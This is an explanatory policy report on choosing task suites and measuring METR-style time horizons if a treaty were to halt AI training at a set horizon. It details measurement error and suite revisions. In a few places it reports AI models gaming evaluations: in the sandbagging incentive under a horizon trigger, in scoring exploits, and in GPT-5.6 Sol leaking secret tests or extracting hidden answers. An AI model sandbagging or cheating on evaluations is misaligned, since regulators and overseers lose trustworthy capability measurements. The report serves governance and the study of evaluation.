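# Which tasks to measure when a treaty halts AI development at a set task horizon

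## Halting AI training at a set number of hours

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies produce them in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips take weeks or months to adjust the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and campaigners, and lately some AI executives, have argued that governments should agree to slow, cap or stop these runs. They worry about threats including AI-assisted cyber attacks, biological weapons and systems that people can no longer control.

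Any such agreement needs a rule for when its restrictions begin. In a capability-triggered halt, states let training continue but commit in advance to stop it once AI systems reach a stated level of ability. That level could be measured by how long tasks take a skilled person. For example, states would stop frontier training when the best AI agents (models that work through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser) can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.

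Two simpler treaty designs don't require testing what AI can do. An immediate ban applies from the day it enters into force, whatever AI can do by then. The campaign group PauseAI wants a global pause like this because it believes no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long while others keep training. A compute cap limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform, in a training run. Inspectors can check compliance with a cap by tracking chips and data centres, even before a dangerous model exists.

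Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on computation does not pause AI development, even if states set it below what developers commonly use, because better training data and algorithms continue to improve the models. A capability trigger would register that improvement, but it is less clear whether it would register the dangerous kind. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, designed a "Compute Pause Button" for large training runs and decided against tests as the main trigger, since testers can only look for dangers they have already thought of. They give tests a smaller role, in which regulators would revise the FLOP limit when a new model matches the previous best scores with less computation.

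Finke, discussing when states should relax an agreement, argues that the more accurately a condition captures the risk, the harder it generally is to establish beyond dispute that the condition holds. The same trade-off applies to starting a halt. Officials can count FLOP, but the count is only loosely related to danger. An expert's judgment may track the danger much more closely and still fail to convince a rival government. A threshold in hours is appealing mainly because it falls somewhere between the two in both accuracy and ease of proof.

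### What the hours measure

Suppose a bookkeeper takes two minutes to enter an invoice, two hours to reconcile a month of bank statements, and forty hours to sort out a year of neglected accounts. An AI agent then tries many jobs of each length. If it nearly always enters the invoices correctly, gets about half of the two-hour jobs right, and almost never sorts out the neglected accounts, its time horizon is about two hours.

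The nonprofit evaluator METR gives its current definition of a time horizon (or task horizon) in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has a given chance of success, according to a curve METR fits to its test results. METR usually uses a 50% chance but also publishes horizons at 80%. The human times come mostly from skilled professionals whom METR pays to do the same tasks.

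According to METR, a 50% time horizon of two hours means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

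The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human, not how long an AI can work on its own, as many people assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Running for days doesn't give an agent a long horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is one that nobody can easily divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

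The other common misreading, which matters more for a treaty, is that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do a day's work and one with a 40-hour horizon can do a week's. METR rejects this inference. Its human testers start each task with little context, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who has been in a job for years would often be much faster because they know the work. METR's tasks are also mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a program that can mark the result. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The resemblance to a working week is therefore not a sound reason for negotiators to settle on 40 hours.

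### What published proposals use as a trigger

Most detailed proposals for an international agreement limit the computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the 10^24 FLOP limit, so the cap would in practice have stopped frontier training on the day it took effect.

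*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts similar limits into treaty language. Article IV also includes a capability trigger, which would let a new international agency pause a permitted run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". But the article does not define "worrisome", and the agency alone would decide when the run could resume.

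The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies mainly on such judgement. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose using a compute threshold only to decide which models to supervise. Government AI safety institutes would then examine those models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from misuse or loss of control, the states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty sets no score or list of abilities in advance.

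Problems with current tests are a reason to leave the decision open. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers phrase their instructions can shift a model's results considerably, and that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are both reliable and comprehensive. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti recommends first deciding what evidence would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI's help, and then designing tests to provide it. A time horizon does poorly by that standard because it measures the length of tasks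 AI can do, and someone still has to argue that the danger starts at that length.

The research organisation Forethought sketched a proposal in which the United States would commit in advance to a one-month pause in frontier development at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI drastically speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. During that month, countries that had also verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention on how to govern what came next. A panel of leading experts would decide when to begin the pause, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The threshold should fall before AI poses a serious risk of takeover, but late enough for politicians to see that something drastic is near. One reader objected that a benchmark might trigger the pause when no explosion was under way, and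 suspected that some countries would offer generous concessions because they never expected to have to honour them. Both objections would also apply to a horizon cutoff.

In 2026 the discussion moved towards "pacing", a looser word than halting. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter does not specify a trigger. A later report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes an if-then rule under which companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safer uses once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. It leaves the thresholds to later analysis.

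Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to pace AI development without ending training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt at global coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Its closest equivalent to a trigger is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to improve its successors. Because that rule compares new models with existing ones, it would apply repeatedly but never stop training.

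The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. In the group's own scenario for such a deal, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's first principle is a prohibition on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, which limits the speed of development but sets no fixed level of ability at which all development stops.

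The same group has come closest to putting a number on ability. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the government tighten or loosen its restrictions based on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one score. They also mention a variant that would bar models above a certain score from AI research, but they don't propose the score. They tie the start of aggressive pacing to a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No inspector could test this, because no company will ever face the choice. Lifland and colleagues also warn that by the time people agree that AI has reached the milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

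Others have left the same gap. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) advises the two governments to negotiate "when to brake" instead of how fast AI should move. Wagman suggests warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself and increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests, but gives no quantities. *The Scramble*, a list of unsettled questions about pacing, includes the question of how anyone would know that the condition for stopping had begun to apply.

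None of these proposals includes a time horizon as the trigger or a task suite, the fixed collection of tasks on which to measure one. Scher and colleagues and IFP cite horizon research, but as evidence of how quickly AI is advancing. The horizon trigger is therefore only an idea under discussion. It would give a definite answer to the question in *The Scramble* and, unlike a FLOP limit, would track ability as algorithms improve. But it would also give companies a motive to make their models look weaker than they are (sandbagging), which Lifland and colleagues already expect under their own scheme.

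The level of the cutoff would matter as much as the choice of measure. *AI breakout time* explains that a high cutoff is risky because existing models help researchers build the next ones, so progress speeds up as models approach dangerous abilities. A halt that begins closer to that point therefore leaves other countries less time to catch a violator.

### Forty hours of what?

Governments can argue about the level of a compute cap because they broadly agree on the unit. The lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but they all refer to the same kind of quantity. Even so, the tentative treaty needed a clause on number formats to define what counts as one operation.

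An hour of human work is far less uniform. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizons on two kinds of work differ by a factor of 100, an agent that reaches 40 hours on one reaches only 24 minutes on the other. Two governments that had agreed to a 40-hour limit could each test that agent on a reasonable set of tasks and come to opposite conclusions. They could not settle the matter with METR's January 2026 suite, because METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Until an agreement names the tasks, "40 hours" does not correspond to any particular level of ability, so the signatories have not agreed when to stop.

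## How a set of tasks becomes a number of hours

Most published horizons come from METR's suite, which mixes tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called SWAA, for the suite. They are single steps that take one to 30 seconds.

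One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named it Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1).

### Timing the humans

The human baseline consists of timed attempts by METR's human testers, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The first suite used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. According to *Clarifying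 limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), using ordinary averages throughout would increase the estimated task lengths by about 25%.

METR leaves out people's failed attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR's reason is that many people failed because they lacked the relevant expertise or did not try hard enough, so their failures are little guide to the task itself. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task is long, and ignoring it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that horizons rose by 28–47%. With that increase, a model that METR measured at 30 hours would come out at 38 to 44 hours, so whether it had crossed a 40-hour cutoff could depend on how failed attempts are treated.

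Some tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%. The share is far higher among the long tasks that matter most for a 40-hour cutoff. When METR (2026) released TH1.1, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

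METR estimated the error in these times by comparing different people's attempts at the same task, and earlier estimates with later measurements. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at eight hours could therefore plausibly take anywhere from two to 32 hours. The longest listed times also tend to be too long, because some tasks are in that group only because someone overestimated them. METR tentatively suggests that correcting for this would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out a cut of 60% or none.

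Who is timed can matter even more than how accurately they are timed. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and regular maintainers took to fix issues in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. On work like this, a horizon of 40 contractor hours would be between two and eight maintainer hours. Either group could reasonably be timed, but a treaty would have to specify which.

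### Fitting the curve

Next, METR runs the agent on every task several times, since an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a numerical score, METR sets a pass mark at a human level. For RE-Bench, the mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results.

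METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in the analysis of exams, to the passes and fails:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives a probability of one half, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable.

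Because the logarithms are to base 2, the formula counts doublings, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from 10 to 20. Each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by exp(β), which is about 1.8 at METR's average slope of 0.6. An agent with that slope and a two-hour horizon would pass about 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter.

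Every slope given here is per doubling, which means the logarithms are base 2. Some write-ups of the method use natural logarithms instead. Under the conversion in Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes about 0.87 in natural logarithms for the same curve.

#### Weights and task lengths

Many tasks are variants of one another, and an agent that can solve one variant can often solve the rest. METR therefore groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 variants then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. METR found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

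The spread of task lengths has a much larger effect. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours and few that come close, so most of the evidence about a strong agent comes from tasks well below its horizon, which can produce odd results. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and removing them steepened the curve so that it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Under a treaty, a company could have lowered its model's official horizon by making the model more reliable on easy tasks.

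A handful of tasks can also move the result. About 15% of the suite is public, so a company could have trained on it. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because that removes the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation. Other reasonable curve shapes lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting code. The correction reduced some recent horizons by up to 20%, and a change of that size could cancel a halt that had already begun.

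METR estimates the uncertainty by redrawing the families, tasks and runs at random thousands of times and fitting the curve again each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A 40-hour cutoff lies inside that interval, so two governments could have disagreed in good faith about whether the model had reached it, even using results from the same suite. The interval also leaves out errors in the human times.

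Once an agent has tried a task a few times, more runs would hardly narrow the interval. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent either passed all its runs at a task or failed all of them, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Narrowing the interval requires more tasks, and long ones are expensive to write and time.

#### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

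The logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to all the AIs together. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where the time a task takes a person is almost no help in predicting how hard it is for an AI.

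A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs the different fits nearly coincide, so the latest horizons change little. The correction still matters for a treaty because nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a straight line for longer tasks. If there were another flat stretch around 40 hours, a slight improvement could move a model's horizon from well below the cutoff to well above it.

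Their analysis also scored each AI's underlying ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's series may therefore be a good scale of software ability even where its conversion into hours is poor. This would reassure someone who wants to rank models more than a negotiator who chose 40 hours because of what people can do in that time.

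The formula does not explain why agents fail at longer tasks either. Zhao proved that, at slopes like METR's, an agent's risk of going wrong per minute of human work could stay constant, rise or fall during a task and still produce the same curve, as long as tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The curve therefore cannot confirm the popular explanation that this risk is constant. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, also treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, which depends on the human baseline and the type of task. A curve that fits well for tasks of one minute to ten hours is thus weak evidence about 40-hour tasks.

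### When a benchmark publishes only one score

Most AI benchmarks publish only one percentage for each model, which is not enough to determine both h and β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, therefore assumes that β is about 0.6, its average on METR's own suite. A computer then searches for the value of h at which the formula, given the estimated human time for each task, predicts the model's actual score.

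The method includes two corrections. On multiple-choice tests, the curve levels off at the score expected from guessing instead of falling to zero. Where people often failed, METR lengthens the human times. For example, people completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, so METR divided their times by 0.72. For its own suite, METR ignores the failures instead. An hour therefore isn't defined in quite the same way on every benchmark, even when METR does the calculations.

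On METR's suite, where the full results are available for comparison, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the normal method's, and usually within 25%. This is an easy test because the slope the shortcut assumes, 0.6, is the average for that suite. The real slope is much steeper on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Assuming 0.6 there made OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high score, appear to have a much longer horizon, but the more detailed results showed that its horizon was only somewhat longer.

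METR also excludes a benchmark from its main analysis when human time is a poor guide to difficulty, which it defines as more than half of the models having a β below 0.25. At a β of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. Calculating β requires results for individual tasks or for groups of easier and harder tasks. If only a single overall score is available, the rule can't be applied, and a benchmark that should be excluded may be kept.

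Suppose an agent solves 95% of a suite in which every task takes a person two minutes. Its odds of success are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. Putting this into the formula gives

log2 h = log2 2 + 2.94/β

Lowering β from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the right-hand side from about 5.9 to about 10.8, and h from about 60 minutes to about 30 hours. This 30-fold difference comes entirely from the assumed slope, because the agent's record is the same in both cases and includes no hour-long or 30-hour tasks.

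Solving one more task in every hundred also makes a large difference when the slope is shallow:

| Assumed slope β | Horizon at 95% success | Horizon at 96% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 minutes | 79 minutes |
| 0.3 | 30 hours | 51 hours |
| 0.25 | 117 hours | 224 hours |

At a slope of 0.3, which METR's rule would allow, solving one more of a hundred two-minute tasks would move the agent's estimated horizon past a 40-hour cutoff. This case is extreme because all the tasks have the same length. But METR warns of large errors whenever a horizon lies far from the middle of the benchmark's task lengths, as a horizon near the cutoff would if an agreement combined a high cutoff with a suite of short tasks.

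### Why the growth rate is sturdier than the level

Despite these sources of error, researchers trust the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time is therefore uncertain by about 19% either way, while a single model's horizon has usually been uncertain by a factor of two or more.

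The reason is that many errors affect all models alike. Suppose METR's testers were slow and every human time is twice as long as it should be. METR would then report double the true horizon for every model, so one hour would become two, and a successor's four hours would become eight. Either way, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is unchanged. An unusually easy selection of tasks has a similar effect, since it tends to lengthen every model's measured horizon.

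ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 carried the uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed lengths, through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two testers moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

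An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. Researchers measure older models mainly on short tasks and newer ones on long tasks, so if experts overestimate the times for only the long tasks, recent progress will look too fast. METR thinks such an error would barely alter the long-run doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. It might still distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no measured times. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong. The published data are not enough to tell whether this happened.

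The growth rate also depends on the years measured and how the horizon is defined. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest tasks on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers, whose failures are included in the comparison. By that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Even good measurements of past growth don't determine how the horizon will grow in future. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves that match the existing data equally well but then diverge sharply.

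A treaty cutoff is a level, so errors that leave the growth rate unchanged can still change when a model is measured as reaching it. If the human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3, a model that officially reaches 40 hours may really be at 17 hours or at 92. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would start the halt about five months too early or too late. Using an 80% horizon to make the test stricter would not help. Moss found that 80% horizons shift by about a factor of ten when the statistical model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

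Negotiators could not avoid the problem by writing the doubling time into the agreement instead. The horizon could be doubling every four months whether it is two minutes or two months long, and only the two-month horizon would be a reason to stop.

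## Software and machine-learning tasks

A government looking for an existing task suite would probably start with METR's. METR has revised it twice since publishing its first results in March 2025. The first revision raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, although the model had not changed.

### What the tasks are like

HCAST provides most of the tasks that take people longer than a minute. The 97 that Kwa and colleagues used come from 46 families and cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Each task has written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. In one 56-minute task, the agent gets example files of the same data in two formats and has to work out the conversion rules and write a script that applies them. METR did not try to make the tasks as hard as possible, and expects someone with a few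 years' experience in the field to be able to solve most of them.

For HCAST, METR timed contractors with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times. It paid for up to eight hours per task, which helps explain why so few of the longest tasks have measured times.

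The pay scheme also affected contractors' behavior, because one who was stuck could often earn more by giving up and moving to another task. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors and got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low. Still, nobody has shown that a person given 40 hours would score a 40-hour horizon on these tasks, so an AI with that horizon does not necessarily match such a person.

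METR also reviewed recordings of 50 attempts by people. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up a network connection. AI models rarely need such reminders, so some of the time people spend on a task adds little or no difficulty for an AI.

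In one of the seven RE-Bench tasks, an agent has to predict the best combination of model size and number of training steps for a language model trained with 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The agent may experiment only with runs below 10^16 FLOP, a fiftieth of that budget, so it has to extrapolate from small models to a larger one. AI companies face the same problem before an expensive training run. Other RE-Bench tasks include speeding up a program that runs on a graphics chip and turning GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into a chatbot.

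SWAA exists because even the shortest HCAST tasks were too long to measure early models. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the answer is "credentials.txt". Others involve simple arithmetic, filling in one missing word of code, or choosing which team should investigate an alert. METR's employees did these tasks in a custom web app, because the contractors' usual setup would have added seconds or tens of seconds to each answer.

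GPT-2 got 40% of SWAA right and GPT-3 got 65%, but every version of GPT-4 that METR tested got at least 97%. SWAA therefore helps establish the early part of the trend but contributes almost nothing to measuring a current model. METR concedes that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy tests outside software. This barely affects the trend, because its slope is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

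### Turning a research score into a pass

HCAST and RE-Bench define a task's length in different ways. HCAST's testers worked towards a target score, and METR measured how long they took to reach it. RE-Bench's testers had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and their average score became the pass mark. These testers could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than people would have reached without them.

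On many HCAST tasks, the agent's answer is either right or wrong. Research tasks like those in RE-Bench have no natural end point, because a program can always be made a little faster and a model a little better at predicting text. If the pass mark for these tasks is the human average, an agent that always scores just below it gets the same result as one that achieves nothing.

Scoring RE-Bench against a pass mark can make a modest improvement look large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, succeeded only 4% of the time on RE-Bench, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, succeeded 40% of the time. On HCAST the two were much closer, at 58% and 65%. Some of the gap on RE-Bench may still reflect a real difference in research skill.

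When Kwa and colleagues used the scores directly, without a pass mark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon roughly doubled, from about one hour to nearly two. They think the higher figure overstates what the model can do, because it is easier to average a score of 0.5 than to match human performance in half of all attempts. That is a reasonable argument for the pass mark, but a treaty that included open-ended research tasks would have to specify the mark as precisely as the number of hours.

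### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, which came out six years later. They also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, but two of 32 by OpenAI's o1, released about a year later. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, either with a nonsensical answer or without checking the solution. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and use of tools. These abilities are also useful outside programming, which is one reason to take the trend seriously as a warning.

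The first suite gave a doubling time of about seven months. For TH1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally removed or revised tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors, or agents could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's new doubling time was 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

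Much of this apparent acceleration comes from comparing different periods. The seven-month figure covers growth since 2019, while the 4.3-month figure covers growth since 2023. On the first suite, the horizon doubled every 165 days from 2023 onward. Changing the starting year therefore accounts for about half of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131, and changing the tasks accounts for the rest. Starting in 2024 shortens the doubling time further, to 109 days on the first suite and 89 on TH1.1.

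The new tasks shortened the doubling time because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones:

| Model | First suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
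| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the first suite and 59-fold on TH1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. All but one of the new values in the table lie within the first suite's 95% intervals, so METR had already reported this much uncertainty. But a treaty would need a definite answer about whether a model had reached the set horizon, and a proportional change between suites as large as GPT-5's would raise a model's measured horizon from 26 hours to 40.

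At the same time, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR ran the first suite's tasks on both systems, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. Some of this was chance, since the difference in task scores was statistically significant for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better on Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran on both systems had almost the same horizons on each.

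In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, although the tasks and the agents' answers stayed the same. This was a smaller change than the new tasks had made to the horizon of either GPT-4 or GPT-5.

### Running out of long tasks

TH1.1 was close to saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly every task, almost as soon as METR released it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

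To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The tasks added in TH1.1 reduced the upper end of Opus 4.5's 95% interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper end was 66 hours. That was about 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before the tasks were added.

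In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and counts only five tasks in the suite that take people at least that long.

The next difficulty was cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden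 source code that contained the expected answer.

Counting runs in which a model cheats as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. They could count as failures because the model did not do the work, or as successes because finding a hidden answer can itself take skill that should concern governments. METR says the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. Governments would therefore need to agree on the instructions and on how to count cheating before testing.

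#### The November 2026 update

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced a set of much longer tasks, TH2, and some tasks that need judgement, on which AI does worse. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Both figures come from the news site The Information.

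A working week is about 40 hours, so a halt set at 40 hours on these tasks would begin at about this level of ability. But "about a week" is too vague to settle whether a model has reached the cutoff, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of diagnostics.

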